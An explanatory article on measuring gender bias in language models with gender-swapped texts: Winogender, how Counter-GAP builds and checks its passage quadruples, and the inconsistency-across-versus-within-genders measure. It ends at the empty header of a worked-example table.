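# Measuring gender bias by the inconsistency of a model's predictions on gender-swapped texts

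## What does swapping gender in a text test?

Gender swapping tests language-processing software for gender bias. A researcher records a model's prediction for a text and for a gender-swapped copy, which replaces the gendered words and names with those of the other gender and changes nothing else. The original and the copy form a counterfactual pair. If the predictions differ, the researcher would suspect that gender caused the difference, because nothing else in the text changed.

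Winogender, one of the best-known early tests of this kind, changes a single pronoun. Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. Coreference resolution is the task of deciding which person or thing a pronoun refers to. In one Winogender sentence, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late". Here "she" must be the paramedic, since the person giving CPR is the one in a position to know that it won't help. The same reasoning applies if "she" is changed to "he". In a companion sentence, the pronoun refers to someone who "was already dead", so it must mean the passenger, whatever the gender. A system that picks the paramedic for "he" and the passenger for "she" in the same sentence has therefore used something besides the sentence's meaning. The obvious candidate is an association between paramedics and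 men.

People make similar mistakes. Rudinger and colleagues start from an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon who sees his injured boy exclaims that the boy is the surgeon's own son. Most people reportedly fail to see that the surgeon is the boy's mother.

### The Winogender sentences

The test covers 60 occupations for which US labour statistics give the share of women. Each occupation has two sentence templates, one whose pronoun refers to the worker and one whose pronoun refers to another person, which makes 120 templates. The other person is either given a specific role ("the passenger") or called "someone", and the pronoun can be female, male or the neutral "they", which gives 720 sentences. The sentences with female and male pronouns form 240 pairs that differ only in the pronoun's gender.

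The test works only if the right answer is the same for both genders. To check this, Rudinger and colleagues showed every sentence to ten workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Of the 7,200 answers, 94.9% matched the intended one. The majority answer matched for 718 of the 720 sentences, and both exceptions used "they", so the majority gave the same answer to both sentences in every male-female pair.

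Three publicly available systems resolved some male-female pairs differently. The rule-based system, a 2011 design from Stanford, did so for 68% of the pairs. It applies hand-written rules in sequence and takes gender into account from the first stage. The statistical system, from 2013, resolved 28% differently. It learns weights for simple features of the text, and a feature that joins an occupation to a pronoun can receive a large weight when the occupation is rare in the training data. The neural system, from 2016, learns its own combinations of features and resolved 13% differently.

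| System | Pairs resolved differently | Male pronoun linked to occupation | Female pronoun linked to occupation | Correct, male pronoun | Correct, female pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 68% | 72% | 29% | 44.6% | 24.2% |
| Statistical | 28% | 71% | 63% | 50.8% | 48.3% |
| Neural | 13% | 87% | 80% | 47.9% | 43.8% |

The accuracy columns are averages over two equal halves of the test, which Rudinger and colleagues report separately. One half contains sentences that fit the occupation's majority gender, and the other contains "gotcha" sentences that go against it. All three systems did worse on the gotcha sentences. With female pronouns, for instance, the neural system got 50.8% of the first half correct and 36.7% of the gotcha half.

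The errors also reflected gender gaps in employment and exaggerated them. The higher an occupation's share of men, the more the systems tended to favour male pronouns for it, with correlations of 0.55 for the rule-based system and 0.31 for the other two. Women held 38.5% of US manager jobs at the time. In a large word list that coreference systems commonly used, only 5.18% of mentions of "manager" were female, and none of the three systems ever predicted that a manager was a woman.

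The statistical system changed its answer on 28% of the pairs, about 67 of 240. Yet it linked male pronouns to the occupation only 8 points more often than female ones, and its accuracy for the two genders differed by 2.5 points, or six sentences. Changes in opposite directions offset each other in an average, so the system looks hardly biased when measured by accuracy.

### The idea of fairness behind the swap

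The test rests on the principle that a prediction should depend on what a text says and not on the gender in it. *Counter-GAP* (Xie, Kocijan and colleagues, 2023), a later set of swapped passages taken mostly from fiction, includes this principle in its definition of a gender-neutral model. Counting a model's correct answers can't show whether it meets this standard, because the count doesn't measure what the predictions depend on.

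The 2018 systems could fairly have relied on the fact that most managers were men if the Winogender sentences had been ambiguous, but the Mechanical Turk workers showed that they were not. A system that used the odds properly would also have allowed for some female managers.

The general form of the principle comes from outside language processing. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair towards an individual if it would have been the same in a world where that individual belonged to a different demographic group. Formally, a predictor is counterfactually fair if

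P(Ŷ_a = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_a′ = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every alternative value a′, where A is the protected attribute (gender, say), X is everything else observable about the person, and Ŷ_a is the prediction with the attribute set to a.

Both sides of the equation concern the same person, with the same actual history. They differ only in the value they give the attribute, and changing that value also changes whatever the attribute affects in the person's life. Kusner and colleagues give the example of an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so the insurer overcharges them without ever looking at race. Working out such effects requires a causal model of how the attribute shapes the rest of a person's life, and these models rest on strong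 assumptions.

In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) reduced the idea to a condition that a program can check. They started from a classifier for abusive comments that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. A classifier f has counterfactual token fairness if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every copy x′ that exchanges one identity term for another, where ε is the largest difference one will tolerate.

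A gender swap changes only words, so nobody has to model how a person's life would differ. It therefore misses other differences between real texts. A real comment about a woman may differ from one about a man in topic, tone and detail as well as in pronouns, and a word swap leaves the topic, tone and detail unchanged. Garg and colleagues concede that their version is the narrower one. They also exempt pairs of texts that should get different predictions, such as "That's so gay", a common insult, and "That's so straight", which isn't one.

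Winogender fits this narrower scheme but needs no tolerance, because the model's output is a choice of person, which either changes or stays the same. The flip rate is the share of counterfactual pairs on which the answer changes, whether or not either answer is correct.

Chatbots make the comparison harder, because they write at length and may answer the same prompt differently each time. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), an OpenAI study that varies the user's name, therefore compares distributions of responses. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), Demir, Shen and colleagues ask for the same conclusions, recommendations, assumptions and tone in responses to two prompts that differ only in a demographic expression, but let the wording vary. They found that standard reinforcement learning, a common last stage of training, raised the overall quality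 of responses but widened the differences in quality between demographic groups. They too think that demographic information should sometimes change the response.

### Comparing groups and comparing pairs

The statistical system looked nearly even-handed on one measure and erratic on another because the two measures average and compare in a different order. A group measure averages the scores for all the masculine examples and for all the feminine ones, then takes the difference. The accuracy gap (accuracy on masculine examples minus accuracy on feminine examples) is a group measure, and so is demographic parity, which requires a model to give a positive prediction equally often to each group. A pair measure first compares the two versions of each text, then averages the differences.

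*Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021) sorted 22 existing measures and found that 16 compare groups and 6 compare versions of the same text. All six use the probabilities a model assigns, and none counts changed answers as the flip rate does.

Group measures are practical because they don't need matched texts. They can use any collection of sentences about men and women, although the sentences about women may happen to be harder. Their weakness is that differences in opposite directions can cancel out. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Gaut and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a system links women to "secretary" with 60% accuracy and men with 20%, while the figures for "doctor" are reversed. The average accuracy over the two occupations is 40% for both genders.

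Garg and colleagues show that a classifier can pass either kind of test and fail the other. Suppose two identity terms appear in entirely different kinds of comments. A classifier could be right about every comment that people actually wrote, and so perform equally well for both groups, but make errors when the terms are swapped. Another classifier could give identical predictions within every pair but be right only about the kinds of comments in which one group appears, and so perform worse for the other group.

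Rosenblatt (2022) challenges this division in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, arguing that any algorithm that is counterfactually fair in the sense of Kusner and colleagues also has demographic parity, and that any algorithm with demographic parity can be made counterfactually fair with a trivial modification. The first claim carries over to swapped texts, because a model that never changes its answer within a pair gives both genders the same answers and therefore equal rates. The second is less useful for testing a finished model, because we can't infer how often the existing model flips from the fact that a modified version would pass. An 8-point difference in rates, for example, occurred alongside a flip rate of 28%.

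Consistency alone doesn't make a model good either. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), a collection of language-understanding tests, included Winogender as a true-or-false task and reported a "gender parity score", the percentage of pairs on which the two predictions agree. BERT, a leading language model of the time, scored 97.8 on parity but only 51.7% on accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A program that always returned the same answer would score 100 on parity. A milder form of this probably explains some of the 2018 neural system's low flip rate. It linked most pronouns of either gender to the occupation, though only half of the sentences called for it.

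Researchers still use both kinds of measure. *Correct-Detect* (2025) compares groups and reports that language models were less accurate on sentences with female pronouns, while people scored about the same on sentences with female (49.14%) and male (52.86%) pronouns. *Unequal Verdicts* (2026), which studies fake news detection, reports both flip rates and male-female disparities. For generative models, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, recommend paired prompts because otherwise the effect of the prompt gets mixed up with the effect of the group.

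### Winogender after 2018

The 2018 percentages come from three systems that nobody would choose now, and later models do far better on the same sentences. *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?* (2022) found that the larger models in each family had higher accuracy and higher parity on Winogender. In *WinoPron* (2024), Gautam, Steuer and colleagues measured a top score of 97.5 out of 100, from the largest version of the language model FLAN-T5.

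Rudinger and colleagues warned that their sentences can demonstrate gender bias but cannot prove its absence, so a near-perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Two 2026 studies using sentences related to Winogender support this warning. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) gives examples in which a model resolves a counter-stereotypical sentence correctly, but follows the stereotype in most attempts when the sentence contains a language learner's mistakes. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) had models fill in a missing "he" or "she", with and without a preceding sentence about the other person. The added sentence carried no information about the missing pronoun, but it shifted the models' choices, and the link to occupational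 stereotypes weakened or disappeared.

Gautam and colleagues found typing errors in the sentences, and paired templates that were not parallel up to the pronoun, though the design requires them to be. Of the 120 templates, 89 used forms like "he" and "she" and only 4 used forms like "him". They wrote a new set of 360 templates with each grammatical form equally represented. Every system they tried scored lower on the new set, by 10 points on average, and the score of 97.5 fell to 88.8. Some of that drop comes from the larger share of "him" and "her" sentences, on which all the models did worse.

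## How is a valid gender-swapped text made?

A gender-swapped text is a fair test only if the swap changes the gender but not the correct answer. Rudinger and colleagues ensured this by writing their own short sentences. Xie and colleagues used passages from real books, which are harder to swap. The swapped copy may contradict common knowledge, for instance by giving a historical figure the wrong gender. The swap may also change whom a pronoun refers to, or make that ambiguous. Most of the steps in building their dataset, Counter-GAP, are meant to exclude such passages.

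### Finding the passages

Xie and colleagues searched 1,575 fiction books from two digital collections, Project Gutenberg and BookCorpus. Fiction rarely involves real people, so a gender swap is less likely to produce a false statement about one. Software found the personal names and every "he", "him", "his", "she", "her" and "hers". Another program inferred each name's gender from usage statistics, starting with those for English-speaking countries. If a name had a title such as "Mr.", the title determined its gender.

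Each passage surrounds a pronoun and has at most five sentences, with exactly two masculine and two feminine names. The two names that match the pronoun's gender are the candidates, since with only one the pronoun's gender would give the answer away. The swap uses the other two names.

The pronoun also has to be hard to resolve, so Xie and colleagues took three sentence patterns from GAP, a set of Wikipedia passages that Webster, Recasens and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Mind the GAP*.

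| Pattern | Position of names and pronoun | Example from GAP |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun last | Both names in one sentence, the pronoun in the same sentence or the next | Fujisawa joins Mari Motohashi's rink and moves back to Kitami, "where she had spent her junior days" |
| Pronoun in the middle | The first name in one sentence, the pronoun and then the second name in the next | McFerran has a horse farm. "After his death in 1885, John E. Green acquired the farm" |
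| Pronoun first | The pronoun and then both names in one sentence | "Judging that he is suitable to join the team, Butcher injects Hughie" |

In the second and third patterns, the pronoun must be in a subordinate clause that opens its sentence, or be a possessive in an opening phrase such as "after his death". Without this rule, the pronoun in the second pattern would tend to refer to the first name, and a model could do well by always picking that name. After this filtering, 2,585 passages remained.

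### Four versions of one passage

In one of the passages, four characters are talking. Dora says "You ought not to bet, especially on Sunday", and Alice alters the remark. Oswald then urges Denny to speak up, "for he saw that his youthful friend had got an idea". "He" must be Oswald, since the person urging Denny to speak is the one who noticed Denny's idea.

A program makes three more versions of this text. In the gender-controlled version, it swaps Oswald with Denny and Dora with Alice, and keeps every other word the same. In the two gender-swapped versions, it replaces each gendered word with its counterpart from a word list, so that "he" becomes "she" and "his" becomes "her". It also swaps each masculine name with a feminine one. There are two gender-swapped versions because the names can be paired in two ways.

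| Version | Mentions the bet | Alters the remark | Asks | Has the idea | Pronoun | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Dora | Alice | Oswald | Denny | he | Oswald |
| Gender-controlled | Alice | Dora | Denny | Oswald | he | Denny |
| Gender-swapped 1 | Oswald | Denny | Dora | Alice | she | Dora |
| Gender-swapped 2 | Denny | Oswald | Alice | Dora | she | Alice |

The four versions form a quadruple. Xie and colleagues write the original as s(P, C₁, C₂, O₁, O₂), where P is the pronoun, C₁ and C₂ are the candidates, O₁ and O₂ are the names of the other gender, and s is the rest of the passage. The gender-controlled version is s(P, C₂, C₁, O₂, O₁). A tilde marks text whose gendered words have changed, so the swapped versions are s̃(P̃, O₁, O₂, C₁, C₂) and s̃(P̃, O₂, O₁, C₂, C₁).

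The right answer is always the person who asks, so a model that interprets the story correctly would get all four right. Replacing Oswald with Dora changes the name as well as the gender, and the new name may itself affect the model's prediction. The gender-controlled version replaces Oswald with Denny to measure the effect of changing only the name.

Xie and colleagues only swapped names already in the text, so all four versions contain the same four names. They didn't bring in new names because they wanted candidates that occur together naturally in a real text. A new name might be rarer than the others or belong to a different period, which matters because language models don't treat names as interchangeable.

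This isn't possible for a text about one person. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), which tests language models that sort emergency patients by urgency, draws the new first name from a pool that matches the patient's race and new gender. To separate the effect of gender from the effect of the name, it also makes versions that change only the gender, as in "Keisha, 59-year-old male", or only the name, as when Keisha becomes Aaliyah.

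### Checking the versions

Three workers on Mechanical Turk read each version and highlighted the names that the pronoun referred to, and the majority decided the answer. That makes 12 readings per quadruple and about 31,000 in all.

Xie and colleagues then discarded whole quadruples for any of three reasons:

- a version contradicted common sense;
- the majority answer did not fall on the same position in all four versions;
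- the passage mentioned real people.

The second check also catches some mistakes by the program that guesses the gender of names. If the program labels a woman's name as a man's, the pronouns in the passage no longer match the characters, and the workers are likely to give conflicting answers.

Finally, they removed quadruples at random until there were equal numbers of masculine and feminine originals. This left 1,002 quadruples, or 4,008 texts, with an average agreement of 86.5% between the workers on each text. The process removed 61% of the passages, but this is not the failure rate of swapping, because it includes an unstated number removed at random.

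A swapped copy could pass all these checks and still read less naturally than the original, which would make it harder for a model for reasons unrelated to gender. To test this, Xie and colleagues compared the accuracy of four coreference models on the texts with the original gender and those with the swapped gender. The largest difference was 0.6 percentage points, and none was statistically significant. Swapping didn't make the texts noticeably harder overall, but these are averages, so some passages may have become harder and others easier.

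Even after filtering, about half of the texts come from historical fiction, so they may reveal little about present-day stereotypes. The method also covers only two genders.

### Hand-written templates

A template's author controls every word and can choose situations that fit either gender, so few texts have to be discarded. But the sentences are artificial, and writing them is harder than it looks. When Gautam and colleagues corrected the Winogender templates, they found other problems besides typing errors.

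Winogender had hardly any templates with forms like "him" and only 27 with possessives like "his". A pronoun's grammatical form can greatly affect a model's accuracy. On the corrected sentences, the largest FLAN-T5 model was right 96.3% of the time for forms like "he" and 78.6% for forms like "him".

In one of the non-parallel pairs, the counselor discloses something to the patient in the first sentence, and the patient discloses something to the counselor in the second. The pronoun refers to the person disclosing in both, so a model that always picks the subject of the sentence gets both right without using the meaning of either.

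Singular "they" required changes to 17% of the templates, mostly to the verbs ("he was" but "they were"). The "they" versions of these templates therefore differ from the "he" and "she" versions in more than the pronoun.

Gautam and colleagues also describe how easily a text can become ambiguous. If a doctor and a patient discuss "his diagnosis", the phrase could mean the diagnosis the doctor made or the one the patient received. Two of the authors wrote and revised the new templates until they agreed on every one. Another annotator then judged that 98.2% of them had a single correct reading.

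In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection, which applies even to flawless templates. Writers tend to mention a person's group only when it departs from what they take to be the norm, a pattern linguists call markedness. For example, they write "CEO" for a man and "female CEO" for a woman. Many templates state the group every time, so they produce phrases that are rare in ordinary text for the group that usually goes unmentioned. The unusual wording may then affect a model's predictions, and the test would record this effect as bias.

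In experiments on race, Kohankhaki and colleagues inserted words such as "White" and "African American" into templates and had a range of language models label each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. On one template set, most of the models mislabelled positive or neutral sentences as negative more often for White people than for the average group. The researchers doubt that the models are prejudiced against White people. They think the explicit use of "White" causes the errors, but they haven't confirmed this. The result held both for models they trained for the task and for models they only prompted, so training for the task is probably not the cause.

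For gender, the objection is strongest against templates that turn "female CEO" into "male CEO". It is weaker against Winogender and Counter-GAP, which mark gender mainly through pronouns and names, because in English "he" marks gender just as much as "she" does.

### Real text without swaps

GAP itself compares groups of unmatched texts. Half of its 4,454 Wikipedia passages have a masculine pronoun and half a feminine one.

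The patterns initially produced nine masculine passages for every feminine one, so Webster and colleagues sampled the feminine ones more heavily to get equal numbers. Many of the feminine passages were about characters in film and television. Webster and colleagues later excluded many feminine passages because both names belonged to the same woman, such as a stage name and a married name, and discarded masculine passages to restore the balance.

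The two halves can contain equal numbers of passages and still differ in difficulty. Kocijan, Camburu and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *The Gap on GAP*, marked every personal name in the test passages by hand. The feminine passages had more wrong answers to choose from, with 6.30 names on average compared with 5.55 in the masculine ones. The right name also tended to be further from the pronoun. When names were ranked by distance, with the closest ranked first, its average rank was 2.32 in feminine passages and 1.86 in masculine ones.

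A program that picks a name at random has no gender bias, yet its accuracy on feminine passages was 0.849 times its accuracy on masculine ones. An evaluator who didn't know how the program worked would conclude that it favoured men.

Kocijan and colleagues corrected this by weighting the passages so that those with a given number of names count equally for both genders, as do those with the right name at a given distance. With the weights, the random program's ratio rose to 1.000. The scores of most of the 16 real models they tested changed only slightly, so these two differences explain little of the gaps those models showed. But weighting can only correct for differences that somebody has thought of and measured.

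They considered swapping the genders in GAP instead, but rejected the idea because GAP's texts come from Wikipedia, and a swap would make many of the facts in them false. All three later worked on Counter-GAP, which largely avoids this problem by using fiction.

The Counter-GAP passages also allow a direct comparison of paired and unpaired text. Xie and colleagues tested SpanBERT-large, a language model further trained for coreference resolution, on GAP, on the Counter-GAP originals alone, and on the full quadruples.

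| Texts | Accuracy, masculine | Accuracy, feminine | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP (unpaired, Wikipedia) | 85.10% | 79.80% | +5.30 points |
| Counter-GAP originals only (unpaired, fiction) | 75.25% | 78.44% | −3.19 points |
| Full Counter-GAP (paired, fiction) | 77.25% | 75.40% | +1.85 points |

The same model appears to favour men on Wikipedia and women on the original fiction passages. When every fiction passage appears in both a male and a female version, the gap reverses to favour men. The second and third rows use the same 1,002 stories, so the apparent advantage for women probably came from which passages were about women.

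### Rewriting by rule or by language model

Asking a language model to swap the genders could be an easy way to get many more pairs, but the model may swap some genders and miss others. Draelos (2026), in *Matriarchy Classics*, tried this on whole novels. In July 2026 Draelos gave ChatGPT the opening of *The Great Gatsby* and told it to swap only the gendered words. One sentence mentions a dog, referred to as "him", and a Finnish woman who makes the narrator's bed and cooks his breakfast. ChatGPT changed the dog's gender but not the woman's.

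Draelos attributes this to the model's own gender bias. A single example can't establish that, but if the explanation is right, the rewriting model would fail most often on the stereotyped sentences that matter most for bias testing.

Draelos therefore wrote a rule-based program with more than 930 word mappings, which can't change any word outside its lists. The correct swap for a pronoun can depend on context, since "her" becomes "him" in "I like her" but "his" in "her coat". The program marks each such place, uses a language model only to choose between the permitted forms, and inserts the choice itself. Even so, one sentence in the swapped *Gatsby* reads "David put his arm through her abruptly" instead of "through hers".

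In the 3,407 sentences of *Gatsby*, the program flagged 4 pronoun errors, and Draelos edited about 38 sentences by hand after reading the whole text. Draelos edited about 15 of the 7,104 sentences in *Pride and Prejudice* by hand, but the final review of that book covered only long excerpts, so it may have missed some that needed editing.

Some of these edits were matters of judgement. Draelos changed "perfume" to "cologne", and moved a spot of shaving lather from a man's cheek to a woman's ankle. The word list also exchanges "handsome" and "beautiful". Such changes make a novel read more smoothly, but if a model's answer changes in a test, the cause could be either the character's gender or the other altered details. Leaving the perfume unchanged is also risky, since a man buying perfume may be unusual enough to affect the answer.

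Pregnancy has no male counterpart, so the gender-swapped novels contain pregnant men. *EQUITRIAGE* left 22 patient descriptions without a swapped version because they involved pregnancy or conditions such as prostate and ovarian complaints. This is the better choice when testing a model on medical cases, because the right answer for such a patient can depend on sex.

Ordinary web text is harder to swap correctly than a novel that someone has prepared for. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni et al., 2025) swapped genders in news, Wikipedia and other web pages to balance training data. In a sample of 100 sentences, all judged by one person, a method using a word list and simple grammar rules made 40% of the decisions correctly. A second method got 77% right. It skipped sentences with signs of historical or political content, used a language model to choose most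 of the replacement words, and had a language model check the result. The first method picked replacements at random from the list instead of using fixed pairs like "brother" and "sister", so a good word list would probably do better than 40%. But even with the second method's checks, nearly a quarter of the decisions were wrong, which is too many for a test that treats every changed answer as an effect of gender.

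Another filter relies on a model's uncertainty. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which a large language model writes swapped texts for training a smaller one. The method samples several rephrasings of each text, measures how much their meanings vary, and drops the texts with the most variation, for example the top 30%. This suits training data but could distort a test, because it removes the texts the smaller model is most uncertain about, and those may be the ones on which it would change its answer.

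### Languages other than English

English marks gender in relatively few words, but in Spanish a change of gender affects the article and the adjective as well as the noun, so "el ingeniero experto" (the skilled engineer) becomes "la ingeniera experta". A word list that swaps only the nouns would produce ungrammatical sentences, and a model might react to the bad grammar.

*Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that handles agreement. It analyses the grammar of the sentence, changes the gender of one noun, works out which other words must change to agree with it, and puts those words into their new forms. Counting words that did not need to change, 90% of the resulting word forms were correct in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. The method found only about 74% of the Spanish gender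 markings that needed to change.

Some of the misses came from sentences like "él es un ingeniero y escritor" (he is an engineer and a writer). Nouns joined by "and" need not agree in gender, and the method can't detect that both nouns here refer to the same man. *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation* (2023) also reports that, in French and Italian, the method rarely marked articles and similar words for change, and that the right form for some of them depends on the rest of the sentence.

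Grammatical agreement can also be mistaken for gender bias. If a test asks a model to complete "Ella es ___" ("She is ___"), the model may choose "ingeniera" over "ingeniero" because the sentence requires a feminine noun. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) avoids this problem by leaving both the subject and the occupation blank and offering "he" with the masculine noun or "she" with the feminine one, so that both options are grammatical. Earlier work on German, reviewed in *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026), found that grammatical marking accounted for much of the gender bias that standard methods measured.

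Other languages mark gender too little. *EuroGEST* (2025), a test of gender stereotypes in 30 languages, puts neutral sentences inside a masculine or feminine frame. In seven of the languages, the frame had to show gender with nouns because those languages have no gendered pronouns or don't use them in such sentences.

Chinese poses a problem for any method that swaps names. Xie and colleagues call Chinese names gender-neutral in principle, but this is a slight simplification. Du and Zhang (2024) explain in *For the Misgendered Chinese in Gender Bias Research* that the characters often hint at gender through their meaning. For example, 妍 means "beautiful" and is common in women's names, while 炎 refers to flames and is common in men's. This hint is lost in the Latin alphabet, where both are written "yan".

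*Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) tested how well current language models can infer gender from 10,000 romanized Chinese given names, deliberately including many that both men and women have. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Unknown" for 91.8% of the names and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 71.6%. Guessing the more common gender for each name would have been right for 79.7% of the people with these names, on average. Swapping two such names may not change the gender that a model infers, and a model that gave the same prediction for both texts would then look unbiased only because the swap had failed.

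## How are inconsistency across genders and within genders defined?

Both measures depend on whether the model's answers are right. For any text x, let f(x) be 1 if the model resolves the pronoun correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Xie and colleagues don't give the model a list of names to choose from, so it has to find the names and link the pronoun to one of them. f(x) is therefore 0 if the model picks the wrong person, picks neither, or treats both candidates as one person.

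Each quadruple has two masculine texts, m₁ and m₂, and two feminine ones, w₁ and w₂. For any two texts x and y, |f(x) − f(y)| is 1 if the model is right on exactly one of them and 0 otherwise.

### The formulas

A quadruple contains four pairs of texts with opposite genders. Inconsistency across genders, I_across, is the share of these pairs on which the model is right once and wrong once:

I_across = (1/4N) Σ ( |f(m₁) − f(w₁)| + |f(m₁) − f(w₂)| + |f(m₂) − f(w₁)| + |f(m₂) − f(w₂)| )

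Here N is the number of quadruples, and the sum runs over all of them. Inconsistency within genders, I_within, is the same share for the two pairs whose texts have the same gender:

I_within = (1/2N) Σ ( |f(m₁) − f(m₂)| + |f(w₁) − f(w₂)| )

The inconsistency difference is what remains after subtraction:

ΔI = I_across − I_within

With the 1,002 quadruples of Counter-GAP, I_across is an average over 4,008 pairs and I_within an average over 2,004.

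### Why names need a measure of their own

A gender swap also changes the names, and a model may react to a particular name regardless of its gender. Xie and colleagues give an example from the passage in which one character urges another to speak up. SpanBERT-large was right on both masculine texts. It was also right on the feminine text in which Alice does the urging, but it confused Dora with Alice in the one in which Dora does.

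The text with the error differs in correctness from both masculine texts, so two of the four opposite-gender pairs count towards I_across. It also differs in correctness from the other feminine text, which has the same wording except that the two women have traded names and so have the two men. Every role has the same gender in both texts, so the error comes from the names. I_across is 2/4 for this quadruple and I_within is 1/2, so ΔI is zero.

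In another passage, Scotty tells Chris that Denise didn't give "him" any particulars about why she needed a private detective. SpanBERT-large got both masculine texts right and both feminine texts wrong. Swapping the gender changed whether it was right, but exchanging names of the same gender didn't, so I_across is 4/4, I_within is 0, and ΔI is 1.

The predictions of newer models also depend on names. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had five small open models fill a blank in a sentence with one of two first names. Half of the comparisons used two names of the same gender, one popular in the 1980s and one in the 2010s. Overall, four of the five models favoured the older name, and all five favoured the more common one. Some of the preference for older names is reasonable, because the sentences included "just celebrated a 45th birthday".

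The order of the names had a larger effect than anything about the names themselves. The models were between 2.5 and 22 times as likely to choose the first name as the second. This preference can't cause inconsistency in Counter-GAP, because the right answer is in the same position in all four versions of a passage.

Changing names also affects larger models. In *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models understand veiled insults in the dialogue of a Chinese television drama. When they renamed the characters and left the dialogue unchanged, the accuracy of Qwen3.8-Max fell from 67.91% to 58.17%. The drama is well known, so the original names may have helped the model recall the plot. In that case, the drop would still be an effect of names, but a larger one than renaming unknown characters would cause.

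A test that gives each group its own names and makes no comparison within groups can't separate the effect of the group from the effect of the particular names. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, acknowledges this limitation. It uses five names per group and found differences of 1.44 to 2.67 points on a hundred-point scale between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups, in the four settings where an effect held up. A few unusual names could account for differences that small.

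I_within only measures the effect of exchanging names within each gender. If Roxanne and Denise, the women in the detective passage, were both much rarer in the model's training data than Scotty and Chris, the model might fail on both feminine texts because of the rare names. The failure would still count toward ΔI as an effect of gender. Using many passages with different names reduces this problem, unless the women's names are rarer overall. A gender swap also changes pronouns and words like "lady", so it alters more of the text than exchanging names does.

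### What each quadruple adds

Xie and colleagues don't break ΔI down by quadruple, but the formulas allow only a few cases. Let a be the number of masculine texts in a quadruple that the model gets right, and b the number of feminine texts it gets right, each from 0 to 2.

| Right answers (a, b) | Opposite-gender pairs that differ | Same-gender pairs that differ | Contribution to ΔI |
|---|---|---|---|
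| (2, 2) or (0, 0) | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| (2, 0) or (0, 2) | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 | +1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 | −1/2 |
| (2, 1), (1, 2), (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 0 |

Call it a clean split when one gender is all right and the other all wrong, and a double split when the model is right once for each gender. No other case affects the result, so

ΔI = (clean splits − ½ × double splits) / N

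ΔI can therefore range from −1/2 to 1.

Without the deduction for double splits, a model that guessed would appear biased. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a model gets each text right. The 16 possible patterns of right and wrong answers in a quadruple are then equally likely. Two of them are clean splits, which add 2 in total, and four are double splits, which subtract 2 in total, so the model's ΔI is zero on average.

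The same reasoning shows what ΔI measures when gender does matter. Suppose a model is right with probability p on each masculine version of a passage and with probability q on each feminine version, independently each time. A pair of opposite-gender texts then differs with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). The average for the two same-gender pairs is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting the second from the first leaves

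expected ΔI = (p − q)²

Squaring removes the sign, so passages that favour men can't offset passages that favour women. It also makes moderate differences look small. If a model is right 80% of the time on masculine texts and 60% on feminine ones, the accuracy gap is 20 points, but I_across is 44% and I_within is 40%, so ΔI is only 4%. A ΔI of 4% is therefore a larger effect than an accuracy gap of 4 points.

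### Other ways to remove noise

Subtracting the variation within groups from the variation between them is an old idea in statistics. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, apply it to differences in a model's performance across groups of people. Random error in each group's measured accuracy makes the groups look more different than they are. On average, the measured variance between groups equals the true variance plus the average variance of these errors, so Lum and colleagues subtract an estimate of the average error variance.

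With two groups of two texts each and an unbiased estimate of the error, Lum and colleagues' corrected variance is exactly half of what a quadruple adds to ΔI. The correction can change a conclusion. For a model that predicted people's incomes, the uncorrected figures showed clear differences between racial groups and between age groups in how often the model correctly classified high earners. After the correction, Lum and colleagues could no longer rule out that the true differences were zero.

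In *FairPair*, Dwivedi-Yu, Dwivedi and Schick (2024) use a ratio for models that write text. They have a model continue a sentence about John many times, then do the same with Jane in place of John. They then change John to Jane in the first set, so that the names themselves don't count as a difference. Let B be the average dissimilarity between a text from one set and a text from the other, and let V₁ and V₂ be the average dissimilarities within each set. The measure is B² / (V₁V₂). A value near 1 means the two sets differ no more than repeated continuations of the same prompt do.

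Larger models such as LLaMA-13B had a smaller B than the smaller models but a higher ratio, because their repeated answers varied less. A difference and a ratio can disagree in the same way, since inconsistencies of 20% across genders and 15% within them give a larger difference than 4% and 2%, but a smaller ratio. The ratio also can't replace I_within, because with one name per gender, the variation within a set comes only from repeating the prompt. A reaction to the name "Jane" would therefore still count as a reaction to her gender.

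### A worked example

Here is an invented set of ten quadruples.

| Number of quadruples | Masculine texts right | Feminine texts right | I_across, each | I_within, each | ΔI, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
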